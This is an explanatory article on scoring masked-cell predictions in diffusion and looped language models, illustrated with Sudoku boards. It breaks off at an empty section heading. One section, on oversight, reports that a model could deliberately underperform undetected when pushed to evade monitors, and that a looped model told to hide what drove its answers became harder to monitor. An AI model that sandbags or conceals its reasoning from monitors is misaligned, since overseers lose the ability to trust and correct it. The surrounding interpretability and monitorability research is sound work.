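# Negative log-likelihood on masked cells as a probe of model computation: what it can and cannot show

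## What are masked cells, and why score a model's predictions for them?

Some neural networks write an answer by filling in blanks over several rounds, in almost any order. A masked cell is a blank that such a network has not yet filled, such as an empty square in a Sudoku. The network still outputs a probability for every digit that could go there, and a researcher who has the solution can look up the probability of the correct digit. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Because the square is still blank, its score may indicate how much of the puzzle the network has worked out before filling it. The measure has no standard name or founding paper, and much of the relevant research reports other quantities, such as how often the top-ranked digit is correct.

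### How a masked diffusion model learns and generates

Most of the networks that work this way are masked diffusion models, which learn to predict hidden tokens from visible ones. A token is the unit the model handles: a word or part of a word in text, a single digit in Sudoku. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one with eight billion parameters, LLaDA, on 2.3 trillion tokens of text. For each training text they drew a number *t* at random between 0 and 1 and replaced each token with a mask symbol with probability *t*. The model then output a probability distribution over its vocabulary at every masked position, and training adjusted the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that the masks had hidden. The loss, a cross-entropy, counts only the masked positions:

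$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i=\mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original text of $L$ tokens, $x_t$ is the same text after masking, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ keeps only the positions that hold the mask symbol M. The factor $1/t$ compensates for lightly masked texts contributing fewer terms to the sum. Because $t$ varies over the whole range, the model trains on texts with anywhere from one masked token to nearly all tokens masked. It can also use visible tokens on both sides of a masked one.

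The term inside the sum is the log-probability of the correct token at a masked position, the same quantity the NLL probe measures. Scoring a masked cell therefore tests the model on the kind of prediction it was trained to make.

Sudoku fits this scheme easily. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026), a study of the order in which such models fill their blanks, represents a board as a sequence of 81 tokens and treats each empty square as a mask. A smaller board is enough to show the procedure. Each row, column and two-by-two block below must contain the digits 1 to 4:

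```
1 2 _ _
3 4 1 2
2 1 _ 3
4 3 2 1
```

The last cell of the top row must be 4, since 1, 2 and 3 already appear in its row and column. The gap in the third row must also be 4. The third cell of the top row is slightly harder. Crossing out the digits in its row, column and block leaves 3 and 4, so a solver has to consider a neighbouring gap to see that the answer is 3.

A masked diffusion model fills the board in rounds called denoising steps, and at each step it predicts all the masked cells at once. The sampler, the program that runs the model, then commits some of those predictions by replacing their masks with digits that later steps treat as given. (LLaDA's sampler does this by filling every gap and then, in one common setting, masking the least confident predictions again.) Suppose that at the first step the model gives 4 a probability of 0.98 in the last cell of the top row and 0.95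 in the third row, and gives 3 a probability of 0.70 in the harder cell. If the sampler commits one cell per step, it writes the 4 in the top row and runs the model again on a board with two gaps.

The sampler never wrote the 0.95 and 0.70 predictions to the board. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) describes this as the normal case: the model predicts every masked position jointly, but the sampler decodes only the position selected for that step and discards the other predictions. Whether any of the computation behind them carries over to the next step depends on the model's design. Even within a single step, the computation at one masked position can help the model fill another, which is why He and colleagues call the undecoded positions "latent tokens". The NLL probe scores the predictions at these positions.

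Some samplers use the model's predictions for masked cells to choose which cell to fill next. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of ordering the cells with a six-million-parameter Sudoku model. Filling cells in random order solved 6.88% of the puzzles. Starting with the cell whose top digit had the highest probability solved 18.51%, and starting with the cell that had the widest gap between its two likeliest digits solved 89.49%. The model's training was the same each time, so its predictions across the board must have contained a good deal of information about which cells were safe to fill. These figures don't measure the probability the model gave to the correct digit in any one cell.

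Kim and colleagues also show that a perfect model, one with the lowest possible loss, would predict the true probability of each token at each masked position, given everything visible. A proper Sudoku has exactly one solution, so a perfect model would put all its probability on the right digit in every blank from the first step, even where deducing that digit takes many steps. Real models fall well short of this, partly because some of these fill-in problems are computationally very hard. Their early predictions are informative because of this shortfall, since they can show which cells a model has settled and which it has not.

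### The contrast with left-to-right models

Most language models learn only to predict the next token from those before it. On a 16-cell board, such a model learns 16 prediction problems, one per position. A masked diffusion model learns 524,288 by Kim and colleagues' count, one for each pairing of a set of masked cells with a cell in that set to predict.

A left-to-right model that writes out the small board row by row has to fill the harder cell in the top row before the easy one beside it. At that step, its output layer normally gives a distribution only for that cell, not for the gap in the third row. The model may well hold information about later cells, but it has no ready-made output for them. The fixed order also reduces accuracy. In the same Sudoku tests, a left-to-right model with seven times as many parameters, trained without any hint about a good order, solved 9.73% of the puzzles.

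### Direct readouts and trained probes

A direct readout takes predictions from the model's own output layer without training anything new. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used one on LLaDA in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*. They tracked the top-ranked tokens through the denoising steps and recorded when these first matched the correct answer to a school mathematics problem. This does not measure how much probability the model gave the correct answer.

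Researchers can also apply the output layer earlier in the computation. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations, called the hidden state, at each position. The logit lens multiplies a middle layer's hidden state by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's hidden state into token scores. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) did this for four diffusion language models, at several layers and at each denoising step, and counted how often the intermediate prediction matched the model's final output, whether or not that output was correct.

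The middle-layer version, unlike the final-layer version, assumes that the middle layer organises its information in the format the output layer expects. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the middle layer may organise it quite differently. A poor reading there is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

A trained probe avoids the problem of format. Researchers fit a small separate predictor, often a linear one, to hidden states using examples with known answers. Probes can recover information that the model's output does not show. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists examples from earlier research, including the grammatical structure of a sentence and the correct answer to a question that the model got wrong. For left-to-right models, a probe is an obvious way to look for tokens further ahead. The drawback is that the probe also learns,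 and the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes an old worry that a complex probe may infer features that the network itself does not use.

Looped models, also called recursive or recurrent-depth models, embed the input, apply one stack of layers *T* times, then apply the output layer, as Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) define them in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. One model they tested, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, has 48 layers and runs them four times by default, for an effective depth of 192. A researcher can get intermediate predictions by applying the output layer after each pass, much as one reads a masked diffusion model's predictions after each denoising step. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) reports results after each stage for a recursive Sudoku network with only 105,000 parameters. The network had all 81 cells right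 on 80% of the boards after the first stage, and it kept improving on hard boards until about the sixteenth.

The format problem also arises here, and it can be severe. In *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), a Sudoku model trained with five loops did much worse when stopped after one, because training had shaped its early states for further refinement, not for decoding. *Less is More* (2025) gives a Sudoku example from a recursive model with two internal states. One decodes to the predicted grid, while the other decodes to nothing sensible even though the model needs it to produce the grid.

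### Why early answers matter for oversight

Developers supervise language models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. This works only to the extent that the text contains the reasoning that determines the answer. If the answer is already determined before the model writes any reasoning, the text may not accurately show how the model reached it.

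Recent models have made this concern more pressing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimated that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long, though the benchmark had become too easy to support a precise figure. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing, as do models with certain architectural changes.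 They expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

People disagree about how much of this comes from architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reported that Astra loops part of its network, and that safety researchers feared other companies would take the method further. OpenAI replied that it had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. In experiments so far, the effect has varied by task. When Wang and colleagues told a small looped model to hide what had driven its answers, going from four loops to eight cut its monitorability score on a logic task from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores on several other tasks changed little, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examined models that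 reason in vectors instead of words and found that the effect on monitorability depended on the task and the monitor.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google text diffusion model that starts from random tokens, whereas LLaDA starts from masks. It estimates the model's opaque serial depth, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no state a person can read. This depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding left-to-right model if the states between denoising steps are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. Sudoku is a modest setting for testing readings of intermediate predictions, but the correct answer at every position is known.

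### Four claims about a readable answer

Suppose a direct readout of the small board gives 3 a high probability in the harder cell while that cell is still masked. Four different claims might follow, and they are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that the answer is predictable from the visible tokens. This is a property of the puzzle, not of any model, because the thirteen visible digits determine the 3. Even one rule makes the answer partly predictable. Someone who knows only that digits do not repeat within a row can rule out 1 and 2, and so has an even chance of naming the 3.

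Saying that the answer is encoded is a claim about the model's activations. In the loosest sense, any hidden state that stores the clues encodes the answer, because the clues determine it. The claim becomes informative once it limits how the answer may be read from the activations, for example by allowing only the model's own output layer or a linear probe.

A further claim is that the model computed the answer, meaning that it derived the 3 from the clues. A direct readout rules out that a separate probe did the deducing, but the model may still have been trained on the same grid, or have relied on the even chance above and happened to give the right digit a higher probability. Evidence for computation has to come from puzzles that were not in the training data and from cells where such shortcuts fail.

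Finally, the model may not use the answer. It could hold a 3 at the masked cell and still fill in the rest of the board without being influenced by that 3. *What do your logits know?* notes that trained probes measure whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same caveat about the logit lens. To test whether the model uses the answer, a researcher has to change or remove what the model holds at the masked cell, keep the visible digits the same, and check whether the model then commits different digits.

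## How is the score computed, and what does a low value mean?

To score a model's predictions for masked cells, a researcher needs a partly filled board and its solution. The procedure is short:

1. Fix the board: decide which cells show a digit and which hold the mask symbol.
2. Run the model on it once.
3. At each masked cell, read the probability that the output layer gives to every possible token.
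4. Look up the probability of the correct token and take minus its natural logarithm.
5. Average these values over the masked cells, then average the board scores over puzzles.

For one board, the score is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M} -\ln q_i(x_i^{*})$$

where $M$ is the set of masked cells, $x_i^{*}$ is the correct digit in cell $i$, and $q_i$ is the model's distribution there. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* uses the same average over masked cells in its training loss. LLaDA's loss adds up the same terms but divides by the masking probability $t$ instead of the number of masked tokens.

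Take the small board again, and suppose that a fairly weak model makes the predictions below it.

```
1 2 _ _
3 4 1 2
2 1 _ 3
4 3 2 1
```

| Masked cell | Correct digit | Its probability | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, last cell | 4 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Top row, third cell | 3 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Third row, third cell | 4 | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The board's score is the mean of the last column, 0.728. Converting it back to a probability gives $e^{-0.728} \approx 0.48$, which is the geometric mean of the three probabilities.

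A model that ignored the clues and spread its probability evenly over the four digits would score ln 4 = 1.386 in every cell. The model in the example does no better than that in the third row. On a full-size Sudoku, an even spread would score ln 9 = 2.197, and for text the figure is far higher. One model in *Recursive Scaling* writes short programs from a vocabulary of 49,154 tokens, so an even spread would score 10.8 nats. Raw scores from tasks with different vocabularies are therefore not comparable. NLL has no upper limit, so a model can also score worse than an even spread. If it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.001, that cell scores 6.9.

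The score depends on how the cells are averaged. Averaging within each board first, then across boards, gives every puzzle equal weight, however many blanks it has. Suppose a second board has a single masked cell with an NLL of 0.105. The mean of the two board scores is 0.417, but pooling all four cells gives 0.573.

The researcher should also read the probabilities before the sampler alters them. Many samplers keep only the few most likely tokens and set the probability of the rest to zero, which makes the NLL infinite if the correct digit is among them, so *Recursive Scaling* computes its errors from the full distribution. Some models also need an adjustment for position. In Dream, a diffusion language model with seven billion parameters, the output at one position predicts the next token, as in left-to-right models, so *Steering Without Breaking* shifted its readings by one position.

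The choice of board needs the most care. If the model fills some cells itself, it may write a wrong digit. The remaining cells may then have no valid filling, so the original solution is no longer a sensible standard for them. This can be hard to notice, because a board can become impossible to complete before any two digits clash. *Recursive Scaling* checked boards against complete lists of solutions and found that when a new digit clashed with one from an earlier step, the board had already become impossible to complete at an earlier step in 97% to 100% of cases. A safer method is to let the sampler choose which cells to fill but fill them with the correct digits, as *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) does when scoring text.

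### How NLL differs from entropy and accuracy

Entropy, $-\sum_v q(v)\ln q(v)$, measures how widely the model spreads its probability. A sampler can use it during generation because computing it does not require the solution. Top-1 accuracy records only whether the most likely token is correct.

The three measures can give conflicting results for the same cell. The four possible predictions below are for the third cell of the top row, where the correct digit is 3. All four assign the digits 1 and 2 a probability of 0.01 each.

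| Prediction | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Top digit | Entropy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, right | 0.97 | 0.01 | right | 0.168 | 0.030 |
| Narrowly right | 0.51 | 0.47 | right | 0.790 | 0.673 |
| Narrowly wrong | 0.47 | 0.51 | wrong | 0.790 | 0.755 |
| Confident, wrong | 0.01 | 0.97 | wrong | 0.168 | 4.605 |

Under accuracy, one of the two middle rows is correct and the other is wrong, although their predictions are almost identical. The first and last rows have the same entropy, even though one prediction is nearly perfect and the other is badly wrong. Their NLLs differ by more than four nats.

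This sensitivity makes the mean harder to interpret. If 99 cells out of 100 look like the first row and one looks like the last, the mean NLL is 0.076, more than double its value without the error. A slight rise in the mean may therefore reflect a small loss of confidence everywhere or one confident mistake, and accuracy helps to tell these apart.

The recursive model in *Recursive Scaling* sometimes made confident mistakes on Sudoku. It was wrong in 7% of cells where its entropy was near zero, and in 85% of cells where its entropy was high. The AUROC was 0.86, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 86% of the time. Entropy is therefore a good guide to where the errors are when no solution is available, but a fall in entropy alone does not show that a model is getting closer to the answer. If the model's probabilities were well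 calibrated, so that digits given a probability of 0.7 were correct 70% of the time, its mean entropy and mean NLL would be about equal over many cells. A mean NLL well above the mean entropy indicates overconfidence.

### What is left when the clues determine the answer

A high NLL can have two causes: the visible tokens may leave the answer open, or the model may predict badly from them. A short derivation separates the two. Let $p^{*}(v)$ be the true probability that token $v$ belongs in a cell, given everything visible. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) writes the training loss of a masked model as the NLL averaged over this distribution. Adding and subtracting $\ln p^{*}(v)$ inside the sum gives

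$$-\sum_v p^{*}(v)\ln q(v) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_v p^{*}(v)\ln p^{*}(v)}_{\text{entropy of } p^{*}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_v p^{*}(v)\ln\frac{p^{*}(v)}{q(v)}}_{\text{KL divergence of } q \text{ from } p^{*}}$$

Unlike the entropy in the table above, which is computed from the model's prediction $q$, the entropy here is that of the true distribution $p^{*}$, so no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is how much the expected negative log-likelihood rises when the model predicts $q$ instead of $p^{*}$. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions match.

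Suppose a cell could hold 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the model gives 0.7 to the 3 and 0.2 to the 4. Its expected NLL is 0.983, of which 0.693 is entropy and 0.290 is KL divergence. If the answer key happens to contain the 3, the cell scores 0.357, which is better than a perfect model's 0.693, but only by luck. When a board has several solutions, the NLL can be compared with the entropy only as an average over all of them.

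The clues in a proper Sudoku allow only one digit in each cell, so the entropy is zero and the KL divergence equals $-\ln q(x^{*})$, the ordinary NLL. All of the NLL, including the whole 0.728 on the small board, therefore measures how far the model has failed to extract the answer from the clues.

However, blanking random cells of a solved grid often doesn't give a proper puzzle, one with a unique solution. *Recursive Scaling* tried 300 random masks at each of several blank counts. With 40 blanks, 43% of the boards had a unique solution. With 48 blanks, only 6% did, and about two-thirds had six or more solutions. When a board has multiple solutions, its score includes entropy that no reasoning could remove. To read NLL as a failure to extract the answer, a researcher has to check uniqueness with a solver, or start from a proper puzzle and add only correct digits.

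### Usable information

In Shannon's information theory, the clues of an easy Sudoku and of a very hard one are equally informative, since both determine the solution completely. The theory does not account for the work needed to find that solution. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version that does. Its opening example is a set of intercepted coded messages, which carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but only to someone with the computing power to decrypt them.

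Their definition starts with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. Write $f[x](y)$ for the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the answer $y$ after seeing $x$, and $\varnothing$ for seeing nothing. Then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[x](y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

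The first quantity is the lowest expected NLL that any predictor in the family can reach. The second quantity, the usable information, is how much access to $x$ lowers that minimum. If the family contains every possible function, both reduce to the corresponding Shannon quantities.

For the masked-cell probe, $X$ is the board and $Y$ is the digit in a blank. The mean NLL over many puzzles is the score of one predictor, so it sets an upper bound on $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ for any family that contains the model. A low score on unseen puzzles shows that a network of this kind can get the digit from the clues, but a high score doesn't show that it can't, because the same network might do much better with better training.

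*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version for single cases, which subtracts the NLL with the input from the NLL without it. If all four digits are equally common among the blanks, the best guess without seeing the board has an NLL of 1.386, and the three cells of the worked example yield 1.281, 0.693 and 0 nats of usable information. The confident error in the earlier table yields −3.219, and a negative value means the model would have done better to ignore the board.

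The theory also explains how a network can gain usable information about the answer as it computes, without new input. Under the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of Shannon's theory, computing on data cannot increase its information about anything else, so a hidden state computed from the board contains no more Shannon information about the solution than the board does. Computation can, however, increase usable information. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message increases what a reader can get from it. Similarly, a network's layers can turn the clues into a form from which a simple output layer can read the digit.

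How much information is usable depends on the readout. A model's own output layer and a trained linear probe correspond to different predictive families, so they may give different scores for the same hidden state. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold a lot of information about a target but little that is usable, because the encoding is too nonlinear. A direct readout can therefore give a high NLL even when the hidden state determines the answer.

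Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extended this idea by limiting the observer's running time. They consider programs that finish within a set number of steps, and choose the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected NLL. That program's expected NLL is the time-bounded entropy. Their clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string has no more Shannon entropy than the seed, but it looks almost entirely random to any observer limited to polynomial time. Similarly, the clues can determine a digit that a network cannot predict because finding it takes more deduction than the network can perform in one run.

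Xu and colleagues' definition does not count program length, so a predictor that had stored the solutions would score as well as one that deduced them. Finzi and colleagues' definition does count it, and stored solutions would make the program longer. The plain NLL score also ignores program length, so it has to be measured on puzzles that were not in the training data.

### Why cell scores do not give the score of the whole answer

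Suppose that a model predicts every masked cell as well as possible. It may still produce an invalid board if it fills several cells at once. Blanking four different cells of the same small grid shows why:

```
_ 2 _ 4
_ 4 _ 2
2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1
```

Each blank can hold 1 or 3. Filling any one blank determines the other three, so the board has exactly two solutions, which differ only in that the 1s and 3s in the blanks are swapped. If the solutions are equally likely, a perfect model gives 1 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each in every blank. Each cell then scores ln 2, and the four scores sum to 4 ln 2 = 2.773 nats. But each complete solution has a probability of 0.5, so its negative log-likelihood should be only ln 2 = 0.693 nats.

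If the sampler draws all four digits at once, it draws each independently, so all 16 combinations are equally likely. Only two are valid, so it succeeds 1 time in 8. If it instead draws one digit, fixes it in place and runs the model again, the other three cells become certain. The total negative log-likelihood falls to ln 2, and every result is valid.

Turok and colleagues turn this into a general method for scoring a whole text. They replay the sampler's steps, fill in the correct tokens at the positions it selects, and add up the log-probabilities the model gave those tokens just before each step. They treat tokens filled in at the same step as independent. Their method scores each position once, whereas the masked-cell probe can score the same position on many successive boards.

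The total NLL depends on the order in which the sampler fills the positions. The standard training loss averages over random orders and gives only an upper bound on the NLL of the whole text. For LLaDA on text from Wikipedia, Turok and colleagues found that this bound corresponds to a perplexity (the exponential of the mean NLL per token) of 15.29. When they replayed an order that first fills the position where the model is most confident, within blocks of 32 tokens, the same model's perplexity was 14.50.

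*Recursive Scaling* separates the two sources of error exactly. Let $U$ be the set of cells that the sampler fills in one step, $p^{*}$ the true joint distribution over their contents, and $p_i^{*}$ the true distribution for cell $i$ alone. The KL divergence between the truth and independent draws from the model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p^{*}\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i\in U}q_i\Big)=\underbrace{\sum_{i\in U}H(p_i^{*})-H(p^{*})}_{\text{dependence error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\in U}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i^{*}\,\|\,q_i)}_{\text{prediction error}}$$

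The prediction error, which the paper calls fidelity error, is the sum of the model's errors on each cell considered separately. The dependence error is the error that comes from treating the cells as unrelated. It depends only on the task and on which cells are filled together, not on the model's predictions. On the board above, a perfect model has a prediction error of zero and a dependence error of 4 ln 2 − ln 2 = 3 ln 2.

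*Domino* (Ahmed, Chebbah and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from language. Three blanks could read "A dog barks" or "Two dogs bark", and filling each blank independently mixes the two sentences three times out of four. The paper adds a small module to the original network that lets each newly drawn token influence the next one in the same step. When text was generated in only four steps, the module lowered generative perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under a separate language model, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.8. A direct readout of the original network's predictions for each position would have shown no improvement, because that network was left unchanged.

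Measuring both errors requires boards whose true distribution is known. *Recursive Scaling* blanked 48 cells of solved Sudoku grids, listed every valid filling with an exact solver, and treated the fillings as equally likely. It used 50 boards in each of four groups, defined by number of solutions: one, 2 to 5, 6 to 50, and 51 to 500. The paper varied how many loops its looped model ran in each denoising step. It fixed a random order for filling the cells in advance, so that extra loops could not change which cells the sampler filled together.

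Going from one loop to five reduced the prediction error by a factor of between 6 and 43, and further loops helped little. The dependence error stayed the same, as the equation requires. On boards with two to five solutions, a sampler with perfect cell predictions would succeed only 3.0% of the time if it filled all 48 blanks in one step. The model with five loops succeeded 2.9% of the time. When cells were filled one at a time, perfect predictions would give a 100% success rate, and the model reached 97.3%. A model can therefore predict individual cells very well and still have a success rate of only 3% when it fills all the blanks at once. In most of the remaining clashes between cells filled together (83% to 88% on the boards with several solutions), each digit was possible on its own, but no solution contained them all.

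When the solution is unique, the dependence error is zero and the prediction error is the sum of the cells' NLLs. The probability of drawing the whole solution in one step is then $e^{-\text{sum}}$. For the worked example this is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 11%. A low mean can mislead because small errors accumulate across cells. On a board with 48 blanks, a mean NLL of 0.05 gives only a 9% chance of drawing every digit correctly at once.

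### The fixed-board comparison

The score usually falls as a model fills in a board, but in a standard masked diffusion model this does not mean that work at the masked cells continues from one step to the next. At each step the model computes a hidden state at every position, then discards all of them and starts again from the partly filled sequence. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "hard reset". Because the model's predictions depend only on the tokens it can see, running it twice on the same board gives the same scores, and a fall between steps requires newly visible tokens.

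The small board shows what such a fall may amount to. Suppose that a model can only cross out digits by row, column and block, which leaves 3 and 4 in the third cell of the top row, for an NLL of 0.693. If the sampler now commits the 4 in the neighbouring cell, the same rule leaves only 3, and the NLL drops to zero. The model has applied one simple rule twice. It did not solve the harder cell while its neighbour was blank. (The mean over the board also changes simply because the committed cell drops out of it.)

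The effect of committing a digit depends on the puzzle. On the board with two swapped solutions, the first digit determines the other three cells, which the clues had left open, so even a perfect model's NLL falls from ln 2 to zero in each of them. On a board with one solution, a correct digit adds no Shannon information to the clues, but it makes the information already there easier to use.

A fixed-board comparison removes this ambiguity by keeping the visible tokens the same and changing only the amount of computation. In a looped model, the researcher can compare the scores after different numbers of loops. The expected NLL is the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's predictions. The entropy depends only on the visible tokens, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Any difference in expected NLL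 therefore comes from the model's predictions moving closer to the true distribution or further from it. This holds even for text, where the true distribution is unknown.

In *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with a 12-layer model that repeats two of its early layers. They measured how much extra loops lowered the NLL on 1,024-token passages with different proportions masked. The gain was largest at intermediate levels of masking. They attribute this to the model having both enough context to work with and enough masked positions left to resolve. The readout was comparable across loop counts because the same final layers always followed the repeated ones. They also varied the number of loops at random during training, so the model learned to produce usable predictions after few loops as well as many.

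In a separate test they applied a one-layer looped network to Sudoku. On one puzzle, which they present as representative, its predictions had 24 wrong cells after one loop, 7 after two and none after three. These counts don't measure the change in NLL, but they show that the network replaced wrong digits with right ones before it had committed any digits.

*Recursive Scaling* also measured its fall in prediction error on fixed boards, and on the boards with one solution that error is the summed NLL. The readout is again comparable across loops, because the model has one output layer and its training scored the predictions after every loop. *Recursive Scaling* also tracked the model's entropy on fixed boards. It fell with each loop, and the first extra loop accounted for 60% of the total fall over ten. Later loops had a noticeable effect mainly when about half the cells were masked.

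If the NLL falls while the board stays the same, the fall reflects the model's processing, but that processing need not be deduction. A model can lower its NLL just by becoming more confident in digits it already favoured. Suppose it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.7 and another digit 0.3. Doubling the scores that the output layer turns into probabilities raises the 0.7 to 0.845 and lowers the NLL from 0.357 to 0.169, but leaves the ranking of the digits unchanged. This cannot explain Lee and colleagues' Sudoku example, because the top digits changed. Where only a mean NLL is available, a researcher can rescale the confidence of each loop's predictions by the factor that gives the lowest NLL, then check whether the difference between loops remains.

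The model in *Recursive Scaling* receives a signal, running from 0 to 1, for how far it has got through its allotted loops. At the third loop the signal is 0.5 if the model has five loops and 0.22 if it has ten. The signal contains nothing about the puzzle, but the model could learn to make sharper predictions as the signal rises. Scores taken at the third loop of a short run and a long run are therefore measured under slightly different conditions.

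Layers within a single run also share the same board, so a researcher can compare scores across layers. With the logit lens, however, the NLL may fall with depth only because the hidden states of later layers are closer to the input format of the output layer. The tuned lens reduces this problem. As *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes it, researchers train a linear-plus-constant map for each layer to convert its hidden states to that format. They train the maps to reproduce the model's own final predictions, not the correct answers.

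*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) adapted the tuned lens to masked and diffusion protein models by training the maps only on masked tokens. Some diffusion models need another correction because they take the noise level, roughly the proportion of tokens masked, as an input that also affects the output layer. Two of the four diffusion models in *Steering Without Breaking* do this, so for those two the study used a second version of the logit lens that includes the noise level.

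Both studies compare each layer's prediction with the model's final prediction, not with the correct answer. *From Words to Amino Acids* reports the KL divergence between these predictions. Such measures show at which layer the prediction comes close to the final output, but they would improve in the same way even if that output were wrong, so they cannot replace a score against the solution.

If a model carries state from one denoising step to the next, we can compare steps while the board stays fixed. Rozonover and colleagues built such a model by passing the last layer's hidden states into the next step. Its predictions depend on those states as well as on the visible tokens, so they can change between steps even if the sampler commits no new tokens.

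## How early can the right answer be read from positions still masked?

Most published measurements of early answers were made during ordinary generation, so later readings may be better because more tokens have been committed. The clearest comparisons with the board held fixed come from looped models that solve Sudoku.

### School mathematics problems

Li and colleagues ran LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and recorded the first step at which its top-ranked tokens matched the correct answer. At each step the sampler kept either the most confident predictions or a random selection. They also tried adding the suffix "Answer:" to mark where the answer belongs.

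| Predictions kept | Suffix | Matched within 25% of steps | Within 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | none | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most confident | "Answer:" | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random selection | none | 88.5% | 97.2% |

With random selection, the suffix raised the 25% figure only from 88.5% to 94.6%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing is right a quarter of the time, up to 99% of the answers matched by the halfway point.

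These figures cover only runs whose final output contained the correct answer. If a model solved 70% of the problems, a rate of 97.2% would mean the right answer had been its top prediction by halfway on at least 68% of all problems. The figures leave out runs that settled early on a wrong answer, so they don't show how far to trust an early prediction when the solution is unknown.

The suffix had a large effect although it contains nothing about the problem. Li and colleagues describe it as an anchor that shows the model where to put the answer. Without it, LLaDA has to predict both the answer and its position in a 256-token output, so it would do badly if it could predict the answer but not the position. The 7.9% may understate how often LLaDA could have given the answer early. But the suffix can also change what the model writes, so the rows with and without it may cover different sets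 of solved problems.

The gap between the two selection rules is harder to interpret, because the runs also used different block lengths. When LLaDA kept its most confident predictions, it filled the output from left to right in blocks of 32 tokens, so the second half was still masked at the halfway point. With random selection, it treated all 256 tokens as one block, and by halfway it had fragments from throughout the solution to work from. Random selection also commits about a quarter of the positions in the first quarter of the run, so some of the answers counted as early were probably no longer masked, though too few to explain a rate of 88.5%.

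A first match may also not last. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026), a study of diffusion models that handle images as well as text, instead looks for the point after which the predicted answer keeps matching the model's final answer. This shows when the model settled on an answer, whether or not that answer was right. *LEAP* (2026), which proposes a faster sampler, sets a stricter ideal, under which a prediction has converged only if it would stay the same for every valid way of filling the other masked positions. Checking every filling is impractical, so the sampler tests each prediction against one set of plausible future tokens.

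Answers also tend to settle early in later work. *Just on Time* (2026) notes that predictions often stabilise well before the last step, and uses this to stop refining individual tokens. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) compared correct with incorrect outputs, a comparison that Li and colleagues' headline figures do not allow. When the output turned out to be correct, models had higher confidence in the masked answer tokens throughout the run and changed their top predictions for those tokens less often.

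Li and colleagues used their finding to build a sampler, Prophet, which doesn't need to know the correct answer. It computes the gap between the scores of the two likeliest tokens at each position and averages it over the answer region. When the average passes a threshold, which starts high and falls later in the run, Prophet fills all remaining masked positions. It cut the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 on LLaDA and Dream, with little loss of quality. This is better evidence than the first-match figures that an early answer is usable, because Prophet outputs that answer.

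In all these runs, though, LLaDA was also filling in the text around the answer. The results therefore show that it can often predict the answer from a partly written solution, but not that it had solved the problem while the solution was still blank.

### A reserved place for the answer

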